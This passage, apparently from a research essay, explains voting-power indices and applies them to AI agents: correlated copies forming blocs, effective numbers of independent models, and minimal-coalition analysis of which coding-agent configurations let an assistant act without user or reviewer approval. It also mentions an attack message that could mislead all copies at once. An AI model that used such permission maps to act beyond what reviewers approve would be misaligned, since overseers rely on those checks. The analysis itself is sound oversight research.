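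Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, reply that this postulate is about the price of a vote, not its power. An outsider using bribes to get a proposal passed would pay the smallest winning group. The blocker belongs to every winning group, so it can demand at least an equal share of the bribe.

They prefer to compare a blocker with a dictator, an agent that decides everything alone and has a power of 1. A blocker should have a power of at least 1/*k*. When *n* agents must agree unanimously, each is a blocker and *k* is *n*, so each should have a power of at least 1/*n*. The absolute Banzhaf index is only 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. For ten agents, this is about 0.002 instead of the required 0.1, while the Shapley–Shubik index is exactly 0.1.

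The tiny Banzhaf figure is correct as a probability, since nine agents voting by coin toss will rarely all vote yes. But it is a poor measure of a veto's value in a group that usually agrees. Coleman's power to prevent action, which is 1 for every agent under a unanimity rule, describes the veto better.

Abizadeh and Vetta also argue that a bloc containing a blocker should have no more power than its members had in total. The members give up the freedom to vote separately, and they add nothing to the blocker's no, which is already enough to stop a proposal. Both classical indices violate this requirement. Under unanimity, three agents with absolute Banzhaf indices of 1/4 each can merge into a dictator, which raises their total from 3/4 to 1. X and Y, whose Shapley–Shubik indices add up to 5/6, also become a dictator when they merge, so their total rises to 1.

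The objection to adding up influence also applies here. If the sum of several agents' Banzhaf indices has no clear meaning, it matters little that a bloc's index can exceed that sum. This result is more awkward for the Shapley–Shubik index, whose values are supposed to be shares of a fixed prize. Even there, the bloc's index may be higher simply because merging improves the agents' bargaining position.

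Under one postulate, giving a new agent a veto without otherwise changing the rules should not change the ratios between the existing agents' powers. The Banzhaf index satisfies this postulate. If a newcomer gets a veto over X, Y and Z, their absolute Banzhaf indices halve, so X still has three times the power of Y. But X's Shapley–Shubik index goes from four times Y's to five times. Felsenthal and Machover concluded from such cases that the Shapley–Shubik index does not measure influence. Requiring a second chamber to approve each proposal can also reverse the Shapley–Shubik ranking of two agents, but never their Banzhaf ranking.

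### Credit for a unanimous vote

If five equal agents vote 5–0 under simple majority rule, none of them is decisive, because the proposal would still pass 4–1 if any one of them switched. Abizadeh and Vetta object that an index based only on decisive votes gives none of the five any credit for the result, although their votes caused it. Overdetermined results like this one also cause problems in experiments on agents' causal effects.

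Their *recursive measure* gives partial credit. For every possible combination of votes, it scores an agent as follows:

- An agent on the losing side scores 0.
- A decisive agent on the winning side scores 1.
- For any other agent on the winning side, list every case in which one member of that side switches without changing the outcome. The agent's score is the average of its scores in those cases.

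When three equal agents vote 3–0, any one of them could switch and the proposal would still pass 2–1. A given agent is decisive in two of the three possible 2–1 votes and on the losing side in the third, so it scores (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 2/3. In a 5–0 vote, the same calculation goes through 4–1 and then 3–2, and each agent scores 3/5.

An agent's power is its average score over all combinations of votes. Here is the full calculation for X, Y and Z.

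| Voting yes | Result | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | passes | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X and Y | passes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X and Z | passes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y and Z | fails | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X | fails | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | fails | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | fails | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody | fails | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

In the top row, the proposal would still pass if either Y or Z alone switched. Y scores 0 if it switches and 1 if Z does, so its average is 1/2. In the row where nobody votes yes, the proposal would still fail if any one of the three switched. X scores 0 if it switches and 1 if either of the others does, so its average is 2/3.

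The absolute Banzhaf indices are lower, at 0.75 for X and 0.25 each for Y and Z, because they leave out partial credit. Partial credit raises the scores of Y and Z proportionally more than that of X, so the HHI of the shares is 0.40 by the recursive measure and 0.44 by the normalised Banzhaf index.

### What the postulates can settle

Much of the apparent disagreement over the Banzhaf index disappears once its normalised and absolute versions are treated separately. Holler and Napel find that the normalised version fails the donation and bloc postulates, but they agree that the absolute version passes both. Abizadeh and Vetta test the absolute version. The table applies their postulates to the normalised version as well, using the examples above.

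| Postulate | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that can replace another in any winning group has at least as much power | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Giving votes away never raises power | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Absorbing an agent never lowers power | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Quarrelling never raises power | passes | fails | passes | passes |
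| A blocker has at least 1/*k* of the total power | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| A blocker has at least 1/*k* of a dictator's power | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| A bloc with a blocker has no more power than its members had in total | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| A new blocker leaves the ratios between the others unchanged | passes | passes | fails | passes |

The recursive measure passes the most tests, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Abizadeh and Vetta, who proposed the measure, also shaped the tests. They proposed two of the postulates, rejected the one their measure fails, and changed the last one to treat the power to pass and the power to block separately. They give reasons for each choice and accept that postulates can rule out bad measures without picking out a single good one. Laruelle and Valenciano are more sceptical, because they found that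 their measure of success passes most of the tests they tried, including those on donations and blocs. The tests therefore can't even distinguish having power from being on the winning side.

Holler and Napel go further and question whether every good index must give an agent with more votes at least as much power. The Public Good Index, which Holler helped develop, can give that agent less. It counts how many minimal coalitions each agent belongs to. A minimal coalition is a group that can pass a proposal but would fail if any member left. When agents have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes and need 51, the agent with 20 belongs to two such coalitions and each agent with 15 belongs to three. The agent with 20 scores lower, although a winning group still wins if that agent replaces one with 15.

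Felsenthal and Machover regard an index as disqualified if it can assign less power to an agent with more votes. Holler and Napel answer that real power need not increase with votes, because it also depends on which coalitions form. For instance, an agent with moderate views may be decisive more often than an agent with more votes but extreme views. That is a good reason to include information about the agents' views when it is available, but not to prefer the Public Good Index when only the votes and the quota are known.

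Postulates about sharing a prize may also describe bargaining poorly. *Postulates and paradoxes of voting power in a noncooperative setting* (Montero, 2014) examines a popular model in which voters take turns proposing how to divide a prize. The model's equilibrium violates several postulates that Felsenthal and Machover consider essential. For example, voters whose votes can never change the outcome may still receive part of the prize.

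The best defence of the absolute Banzhaf index is its clear meaning. Y's 0.25 is the probability that its vote is decisive, whereas its 0.35 on the recursive measure is an average of degrees of credit and depends on giving equal weight to each possible switch. The Banzhaf index averages over all the ways the agents might have voted rather than assigning credit for past votes, so a 5–0 result does not imply that the five agents have no power. It is the better choice for someone deciding whether to replace one agent on a panel, who needs to know if that would change the panel's decisions. The recursive measure suits questions of responsibility, such as which agents contributed to a harmful decision that all of them supported.

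### Tracking voting power over time

An agent's normalised index can change because its absolute index changes or because the sum for the whole group does:

new share ÷ old share = (new absolute index ÷ old absolute index) ÷ (new sum ÷ old sum)

When the largest of the five agents gave away a vote, its absolute index fell by 11%, but the sum of all the agents' indices fell by 16%, so its share of that sum rose by about 6%. When the largest of the seven absorbed a small agent, its absolute index rose by 3%, but the sum rose by 4%, so its share fell by about 1%.

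A record of voting power should therefore list every agent's absolute and normalised indices. The absolute indices show which agents have gained or lost influence, and the normalised ones are used to calculate the HHI. The record should also include the quota and membership at each date, because new members can give power to an agent whose behaviour has not changed, as happened with Luxembourg.

Someone who tracked only the largest agent's share would conclude that it had gained power, even though its absolute index fell slightly. That small drop doesn't show the larger change, which is that three of the five agents no longer have any say.

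## Allowing for agents that vote alike

The absolute Banzhaf index assumes that each agent votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no, but copies of one model do not vote independently. Suppose nine agents have one vote each and decide by simple majority, and five of them are copies that always agree. The standard calculation does not account for the copying and gives each agent an index of 0.273. All nine shares are equal, so the HHI is 0.111 and the effective number of agents is nine.

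The five copies are a *bloc*, a set of agents that always vote alike, and five votes are enough to pass or stop any proposal. Counting the bloc as one voter raises the HHI of the votes to (5/9)² + 4 × (1/9)² = 0.358, which gives an effective number of 2.8. Even that number overstates how many voters have influence, because the bloc decides every vote. Its Banzhaf index is 1 and each of the other four agents has an index of 0, so the HHI of voting power is 1.

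As a bloc grows, its power rises much faster than its share of the votes.

| Copies among the nine | HHI of the votes | Bloc's absolute Banzhaf index | Each other agent's index | HHI of voting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | – | 0.273 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.547 | 0.234 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.185 | 0.781 | 0.156 | 0.256 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 0.938 | 0.063 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.358 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

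A bloc of four is one vote short of a majority, but it loses only when all five other agents oppose it.

### Why copies do not vote independently

Copies of a model have the same trained parameters, so the same input gives them the same probability of each answer. Their answers can still differ because most systems choose words partly at random and the copies may have different instructions and histories.

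Random choice alone does not make copies of an agent independent in the way the Banzhaf index requires. Suppose nine copies vote on two equally common kinds of proposal. Each copy votes yes with a probability of 95% on the first kind and 5% on the second, drawing separately each time. Overall, each copy votes yes half the time. But the other eight split 4–4 with a probability of only 70 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05⁴, or about 0.0004, so a given copy is decisive about once in 2,800 votes. If the copies voted independently, it would be decisive about once in four.

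The correlation between two copies' votes is the variance of their shared probability of voting yes, divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall fraction of yes votes. Here it is 0.45² ÷ 0.25 = 0.81. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) likewise attributes correlated errors among separate samples from one model to some questions being harder for the model than others. With more samples, the accuracy of the most popular answer levels off at the fraction of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

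### How alike models are in practice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes individual agents as "low variance" because they often act the same where different people would not. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them named a code branch "mvp-game-loop", though they could have chosen almost any name. Even if the other 12 names were all different, two agents picked at random would have had a 35% chance of choosing the same name.

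In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players do best as a group if they keep cooperating, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

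These are examples rather than measured rates, and Anthropic may have picked them because they are striking. Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on its Claude models. It still expects agents that face the same situation to act far more alike than people would.

Agents that use different models can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers sets of 349, 71 and 20 models. In the set of 71, two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. If each question had four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87%, although neither company has announced a connection between the two models. An analyst who grouped agents by model name would miss that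 pair. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so replacing a panel's weakest members with better models may make it less diverse.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. If errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would reach about 98% by majority vote. The best single model was right on 90.5%, but its lead over the vote doesn't by itself prove that the errors were correlated, since weak models can outvote a strong one.

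Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. The figure was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. Some of this correlation would appear even among perfect forecasters, because a surprising event makes all of them wrong in the same direction. The gap between models and people is therefore more informative than the 0.77 alone.

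### Merging copies and using recorded votes

The simplest correction is to merge each bloc into one voter before calculating anything, as in the example of the nine agents. The analyst only has to know which agents form a bloc, either from a list of the models they run on or from their voting records. Merging works well when a bloc's members always agree.

Treating the copies as a single bloc overstates their influence if they sometimes vote differently. Suppose the model behind the five copies leans towards yes or no at random on each proposal, and each copy independently follows that leaning 90% of the time. The outcome then matches the leaning on about 95% of proposals rather than all of them, and each of the other four agents is decisive 7% of the time rather than never.

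Merging is also wrong for agents that debate first and then vote together. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives an example with nine voters, five of whom form a bloc and all vote with the majority of the five. Each member of the bloc has a 0.375 chance of being decisive, up from 0.273 without the bloc, and the outsiders have none. The bloc decides every vote, as the copies do, but its five members share that power equally, so the HHI of voting power is 0.2. Copies make only one decision between them, so whoever controls the model's leaning determines the result.

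An analyst can replace the coin tosses with an estimate of how the agents actually vote together, which avoids the choice between merging them and treating them as separate. The simplest way is to go through past votes and count how often each agent was decisive. This gives sensible results for agents that sometimes agree. In the example with 90% copies, each copy is decisive 13% of the time and each of the other agents 7%.

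The method fails for perfect copies. If one copy switches and the other four do not, the outcome changes only when all four outsiders oppose the bloc, which happens in 1/16 of the votes. Each copy therefore scores 0.0625 and each outsider scores 0. The HHI of these scores is 0.2, as if five agents each had a little power. The calculation holds the other copies' votes fixed even though they would have switched too, which is the same flaw as in Laruelle and Valenciano's example of an agent that copies another.

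Gelman defines an agent's power as the probability that a proposal passes when the agent votes yes minus the probability that it passes when the agent votes no, which avoids this flaw. When agents vote by independent coin tosses, this equals the absolute Banzhaf index. With the five copies, it gives 1 to each copy and 0 to the others. But it would also give 1 to a powerless agent that always happened to vote with the bloc, so with correlated votes it measures association rather than influence. The five copies' scores also still need to be merged, or the HHI is again 0.2.

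The best approach is probably to merge agents that almost never disagree and estimate a joint distribution for the rest. Estimating the distribution takes a lot of data, because nine agents can vote in 512 ways and 30 in over a billion. An analyst with a few hundred recorded votes therefore has to assume some structure, such as a shared leaning for each model. If a panel has never had a close vote, simple counting gives every agent a score of 0, and the influence shares are undefined.

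### The effective number of independent agents

A quicker correction uses only the average correlation between pairs of agents. Let each of *n* agents vote yes with probability *p*, and let every pair have correlation ρ. As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, the variance of the fraction voting yes has *n* terms of *p*(1 − *p*) and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρ*p*(1 − *p*), all divided by *n*²:

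variance = *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*

For independent agents the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*) divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

effective number of independent agents = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.2, this is 1,000 ÷ 200.8, or about 5. A million agents would barely raise the number, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here.

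Researchers have used this formula on several groups of models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs relate, and counted a judgement as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The nine judges were worth about two independent ones. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made predictions about share prices. If their errors had been independent, their majority would have been right 64.9% of the time, but it was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as one model alone.

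| Study | Models | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | about 0.4 | about 2 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Unanimously Bullish* | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

These figures use correlations between errors, which matter for accuracy. Voting power depends instead on correlations between the votes themselves, which can be very different. Perfectly accurate agents make no errors, but they always vote alike, so their votes have an effective number of 1. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used the votes of five models that classified software packages. The number of positive votes per package had a variance of 1.17, compared with 0.38 for independent votes. Dividing five by the ratio of these variances gives an effective number of 1.6. Part of that agreement must come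 from the models being right about the same packages, so the figure doesn't show how often they were wrong together.

The formula also doesn't show which agents are correlated with each other. In the example where five of the nine agents are perfect copies, 10 of the 36 pairs have a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.278 and the effective number is 2.8. The HHI of the merged votes gives exactly the same effective number, as it always does when agents with equal votes form perfect blocs that are independent of each other. Neither number shows that one bloc has a majority.

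Even when every pair of agents has the same correlation, the effective number doesn't determine how a vote will go. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers agents that all copy one common vote some of the time and vote independently otherwise. *Unanimously Bullish* instead assumes that the agents' shared leaning varies smoothly from one proposal to the next, following a beta distribution. The table compares both models with five independent agents.

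| Group | Chance the majority is right, if each agent is right 60% of the time | Chance a given agent is decisive, if each votes yes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 independent agents | 68% | 0.375 |
| 1,001 agents that all copy one vote 20% of the time | 92% | 0.020 |
| 1,001 agents with a smoothly varying leaning, ρ = 0.2 | 67% | 0.0015 |

All three groups have an effective number of about 5. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates a majority's accuracy from the effective number with a normal approximation, which gives 68% here. That is close for the third group but far too low for the second, where all 1,001 agents vote independently in 80% of votes. In both large groups, an agent's chance of being decisive is far from that of one agent among five. The effective number is therefore a useful warning about redundancy but a poor substitute for a power index.

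### Voting-bloc entropy

If nobody knows in advance which agents are copies, an analyst can look for blocs in the votes. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, developed *voting-bloc entropy* for DAOs, online organisations whose members usually vote with crypto tokens. It groups members with similar interests over a set of proposals, adds up the tokens in each group, and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares. In their main version, two members belong to the same bloc if they prefer the same outcome on every proposal or barely care about it. They use *min-entropy*, which depends only on the largest bloc:

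min-entropy = −log₂(largest bloc's share of the votes)

For the nine agents, the min-entropy is 3.17 bits if they are counted separately and −log₂(5/9) = 0.85 bits if the copies are grouped. Any value below 1 bit means that one bloc has more than half the votes, which the effective number of 2.8 does not show. However, min-entropy does not take the quota into account. A bloc with 51% of the votes gives 0.97 bits both under a simple majority rule, where it can decide everything, and under a two-thirds rule, where it can only block proposals.

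The definition depends on what members want, which nobody can observe directly, so *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates the blocs from voting histories. The paper tests this on Uniswap, a DAO that holds a preliminary vote to build agreement before its binding vote. Members should vote more alike in the binding vote, and the average min-entropy did fall, from 0.78 to 0.66. A measure based only on token holdings could not have detected the change, because holdings can stay the same between the two votes.

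For each of 34 DAOs, Fábrega and colleagues sorted members into three groups over rolling windows of 10 proposals. Token holdings were much more concentrated in Optimism than in Nouns DAO (Gini 0.997 versus 0.78), yet Optimism had the higher average min-entropy (0.99 versus 0.88). This could mean that Optimism's large holders disagree more, but Fábrega and colleagues warn that the measure doesn't directly support comparisons between DAOs. With only three groups, the largest always has at least a third of the votes, so the min-entropy can't exceed 1.58 bits even if hundreds of agents vote independently.

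The strict rule of Austgen and colleagues has the opposite problem. Two copies of an agent that agree on 99% of proposals have only a 37% chance of agreeing on 100 in a row, so the rule would usually separate them. With few proposals, the rule also groups unrelated agents. Ten yes–no votes allow 1,024 patterns, so among 1,000 agents voting by coin toss, nearly 500 pairs would match by chance.

Agents also look like a bloc when they agree for good reasons, such as rejecting software that plainly doesn't work. Fábrega and colleagues suggest giving less weight to proposals that nearly everyone supports. Both versions also group non-voters together. This makes sense for members who don't vote because they don't care about the outcome, but agents that missed votes because they crashed at different times are not a bloc. An owner who wants to hide their control of several accounts can make them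 disagree on proposals that don't matter.

### Indices that weigh how plausible a coalition is

The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely. Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, instead give each coalition *S* a cohesion level κ(*S*), which is higher if its members fit together well. In their version of the Banzhaf index, the weight of a coalition that includes agent *i* is

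κ(*S*)ᵇ ÷ (sum of κ(*T*)ᵇ over all coalitions *T* that include *i*)

An agent's score is the total weight of the winning coalitions that would lose without it. The exponent *b* sets how strongly cohesion counts. If all coalitions have the same cohesion, the result is the ordinary absolute Banzhaf index. A Shapley–Shubik version also multiplies each coalition's weight by the usual factor for its size.

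Pitz and Ferraz's clearest example is the West German parliament elected in 1980. Its three parties had 226, 218 and 53 seats, and any two could form a majority, so the ordinary Shapley–Shubik index gives each party 1/3. Pitz and Ferraz instead set cohesion by the distance between the parties' positions on a left–right scale. When the smallest party, the FDP, moved to the right in 1982, the Social Democrats' index fell from 0.285 to 0.218, although no seats changed hands. The FDP left its coalition with the Social Democrats that year.

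An analyst could estimate the cohesion of a group of AI agents from how often its members have voted together. But nine agents can form 511 coalitions, each of which needs a value, and the analyst usually has to invent a formula to supply them. The analyst also has to choose the exponent. Pitz and Ferraz acknowledge that their index takes cohesion as given, whereas real parties choose their positions strategically.

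The results depend on which agents the analyst merges beforehand. In the French parliament of 2024, if the analyst treats the left-wing alliance as one bloc and excludes it along with the far right, no majority is possible and every index is 0. If the analyst splits the alliance and excludes only its most radical party, a majority is possible again, and the moderate left becomes the most powerful group, with an index of 0.384.

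The indices don't solve the problem of perfect copies either. Suppose cohesion is 0 for any coalition that includes some but not all of the five copies, and 1 for every other coalition. The exception is a copy on its own, which also has cohesion 1 because the theory requires every single agent to have positive cohesion. Each copy is then decisive in one of 17 equally weighted coalitions and scores 0.06, while the other agents score 0. The HHI is 0.2, as it was for recorded votes. Cohesion is useful for modelling alliances that are unlikely to form, but an analyst still has to merge perfect copies before calculating the indices.

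### Rules or behaviour

All these corrections use information about the agents, and some researchers think a measure of voting power shouldn't use it. They think power depends on the voting rules, not on how people happen to vote.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss model against election results. If voters tossed coins, the winning margin as a share of the vote would shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of voters, so large elections would nearly always be very close. In US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the margins in states shrank only as *n* to the power of −0.16, rather than −0.5. Elections to US legislatures and national elections in Europe showed a similarly weak relationship between margin and number of voters.

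They attributed this to swings in opinion that move many voters at once. To check, they shifted the results in all congressional districts so that each national vote was tied, then assigned the districts to states at random. This removed the national, regional and state swings, and the exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what the coin-toss model predicts.

The difference changes how many votes a representative should get. Under the coin-toss model, a representative of 400 agents needs twice the voting power of a representative of 100. Gelman and colleagues found that the chance of a decisive vote fell roughly as 1/*n*⁰·⁹, so the representative of 400 would need about 3.5 times the power. They consider weights proportional to population basically fair and say the square-root rule is unfair to large states.

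Defenders of the standard indices reply that constitutional power is a different question. Dennis Leech argued that every combination of votes counts because each voter has a right to choose freely, whatever the voters are likely to do. A constitution may last for decades, so its designers should not give a state extra votes because its elections are currently one-sided. Gelman and colleagues agree with that last point, but they object that treating all voters equally doesn't require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model can give every voter the same role and still allow for swings, and they think a general rule should at least fit elections on average. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) similarly argues that power indices depend on a statistical model of voting even when they look like pure definitions.

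An experiment described in *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* provides evidence that the indices can describe bargaining under controlled conditions. Subjects traded votes in supervised chat rooms designed to remove other political influences. Two standard indices reflected the power of the subjects' blocks of votes, while vote shares did not. The experiment doesn't answer the objection about elections, because it removed the kinds of outside influence that make real voters vote alike.

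For AI agents, the better measure depends on whether the models have already been chosen. A designer who sets the quota for a panel of nine before then has good reason to calculate influence from the voting rules alone, which gives each seat 0.273. Someone auditing the panel after an operator has filled five seats with copies of one model should treat those copies as one voter with five votes. If operators usually fill most seats with the same model because it is cheapest, the designer should allow for this too, much as Gelman and colleagues think constitutions should allow for swings.

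Past behaviour can also make agents look more independent than they are. Copies with different instructions may often disagree on routine proposals, but an attacker's message that misleads one may well mislead all five. Anyone worried about such an attack should calculate the indices with the copies merged, even if their voting records are quite different.

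## Finding who can act alone: measures based on minimal coalitions

Much of what AI agents do involves no vote. A coding agent edits files and runs commands because its permissions allow it, sometimes after a person or another program approves the step. It can also hand parts of the work to other agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that can freely read files and edit those in its own project, but needs an AI classifier to clear riskier steps, such as most shell commands. Even without a vote, an analyst can work out which groups of participants can bring about a given result.

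To find who can act alone, we can look for minimal coalitions, which are groups that can bring about an outcome but could not if any member left. The Public Good Index uses them for votes. In the invented software team, a release needs three of the four votes and B's key. If the publishing system enforces the vote, the only minimal coalition is A and B, who together have three votes and the key. If B's key works without a vote, B alone is a minimal coalition, even if the team's rules forbid using the key that way.

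### Listing minimal coalitions

To list the minimal coalitions for an outcome, an analyst tests groups of participants from the smallest up. Whenever a group succeeds, the analyst records it and skips every larger group that contains it. Here are the lists for a payment under four arrangements.

| Who can make the payment | Minimal coalitions | Fewest participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | {A} | 1 |
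| Agent A or agent B | {A}, {B} | 1 |
| Agent A with reviewer R's approval | {A, R} | 2 |
| Agent A, or agents B and C together | {A}, {B, C} | 1 |

In the last row, A succeeds alone, while B and C each fail alone. The analyst can skip every larger group that contains A, which leaves only B and C together to test. They succeed, so the minimal coalitions are A alone and B with C.

The list of minimal coalitions fully describes who can do what, because a group succeeds exactly when it contains a listed coalition. Any extra members can stay idle. The list can have at most 252 coalitions for 10 agents and 184,756 for 20 (Kirsch and Langner, 2008, *Power indices and minimal winning coalitions*). Permission systems probably have far shorter lists, since most steps need only one or two approvals.

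A participant belongs in a minimal coalition only if the outcome can't happen without its contribution. When a Claude Code agent hands a task to another agent, the classifier can block the handover, so its approval is necessary. When the results come back, the classifier can only attach a warning, so it isn't in any minimal coalition for that step.

### AuthorityLens

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses minimal coalitions to compare three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode. It examines 13 configurations, which differ in what the agent may do and who has to approve it. It checks each one against the same list of 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the agent's workspace. It defines each outcome by its result rather than by the tool that produces it, so deploying software counts only if the running application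 changes.

Chen and colleagues found the coalitions by reading each product's source code and carrying out the operations in simulated environments. They supplied the reviewers' decisions themselves, so the study measures whether an approval is necessary, not whether a reviewer would give it.

Two of their measures describe a whole configuration. *System authority* is the fraction of the 599 outcomes that the configuration can achieve at all. *Authority separation* is the smallest number of participants that can achieve an outcome, averaged over the achievable outcomes. The third measure, *principal authority*, is an influence score for a single participant:

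principal authority of *i* = (1/*d*₁ + 1/*d*₂ + … + 1/*d*₅₉₉) ÷ 599

For each outcome, *d* is the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes *i*. If none does, the term is 0. In Codex's Ask mode, the assistant can achieve 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user's approval, so its score is (318 + 279/2) ÷ 599 = 0.764. The user's score is (279/2) ÷ 599 = 0.233.

| Configuration | Outcomes achievable | By the assistant alone | Average participants needed | Assistant's score | Outcomes that need the user |
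|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask | 597 | 318 | 1.47 | 0.764 | 279 |
| Codex Auto | 597 | 318 | 1.47 | 0.764 | 0 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0 |
| OpenCode Build | 537 | 537 | 1.00 | 0.896 | 0 |
| OpenCode Plan | 537 | 537 | 1.00 | 0.896 | 0 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 1.86 | 0.527 | 473 |
| Gemini Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 2.84 | 0.338 | 473 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 1.01 | 0.916 | 7 |
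| Gemini Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 1.99 | 0.468 | 7 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 1.09 | 0.121 | 7 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to the 597 that the system could already achieve. Its main effect is that the assistant no longer needs anyone's approval, which raises the share of outcomes it can achieve alone from 53% to 100%.

Model review in Gemini has the opposite effect. In Yolo mode, the user has to confirm only seven outcomes, so the assistant scores 0.916. With model review on, all but 11 of the 552 achievable outcomes need an AI reviewer's approval. The assistant's score falls to 0.468 and the reviewer's is 0.450, although the system can still achieve everything it could before.

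A mode's name does not reliably indicate what agents can achieve in it. OpenCode and Gemini both have a Plan mode, intended for planning work rather than doing it. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the main agent's file-editing tool but leaves it other tools with the same effects, so it can achieve exactly what it can in Build mode. Gemini's Plan mode removes the general tool for running commands, and the number of achievable outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

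Adding agents doesn't necessarily add checks either. A Codex assistant can start further assistants, which inherit its permissions. In Ask mode each of them scores 0.764, the same as the first assistant, whose score doesn't change. Chen and colleagues call this *replication*, as opposed to *separation*, in which a new participant's contribution becomes necessary. OpenCode's four kinds of helper agent all match the main agent's score of 0.896, even the one meant only for exploring code. Gemini's helpers vary more. A general-purpose one matches the assistant in every mode that allows commands, one for investigating code scores at most 0.115, and one for answering questions about the program scores 0.

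Adding a reviewer can also give authority to a new party. In Codex's Auto mode, an AI reviewer replaces the user and scores 0.457, almost twice the user's 0.233 in Ask mode. Like the user, the reviewer gets half the credit for each of the 279 reviewed outcomes, which adds up to 0.233. The rest of its score comes from 134 outcomes that it can achieve without the assistant.

### Capacity or share

Principal authority measures how much an agent could do, and its scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. The Shapley–Shubik index divides a total of 1 among the agents. The two measures differ, for example, when either A alone or B and C together can make a payment.

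Kirsch and Langner's formula calculates an agent's Shapley–Shubik index from the list of minimal coalitions. For each coalition that includes the agent, the formula adds 1 divided by the coalition's size. For each pair of coalitions whose union includes the agent, it subtracts 1 divided by the union's size. If there are more than two coalitions, it adds the corresponding terms for unions of three, subtracts those for unions of four, and so on. Here A gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and B and C each get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

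| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Deegan–Packel index | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Public Good Index | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The Deegan–Packel index divides a total score of 1 equally among the minimal coalitions, then divides each coalition's share equally among its members. *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (2008) shows that this index and the Public Good Index are quick to compute once the minimal coalitions are listed, but that the Deegan–Packel index can also give a stronger agent a lower score than a weaker one. The Public Good Index is particularly unsuitable here because it doesn't distinguish A, who can pay alone, from B, who can't. Felsenthal and Machover think that Luther Martin's attempt in the 1780s to measure the power of the American states was closest to the Public Good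 Index.

Capacity is the right measure when the worry is misuse, because an attacker who takes over A can make the payment no matter how many other agents could also make it. If ten agents can each pay alone, each has a capacity of 1, which correctly reflects that there are ten separate ways for the payment to go wrong. The Shapley–Shubik index gives each of them 0.1, so A would look safer every time someone added another agent with the same permissions.

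A share is better for dividing something, such as a fee, and for judging how much the system depends on an agent. If one of the ten agents crashes, the other nine can still make the payment, so 0.1 describes the system's reliance on that agent better than 1 does. Checking whether an agent belongs to every minimal coalition is a more direct test of dependence, because the system cannot act without such an agent.

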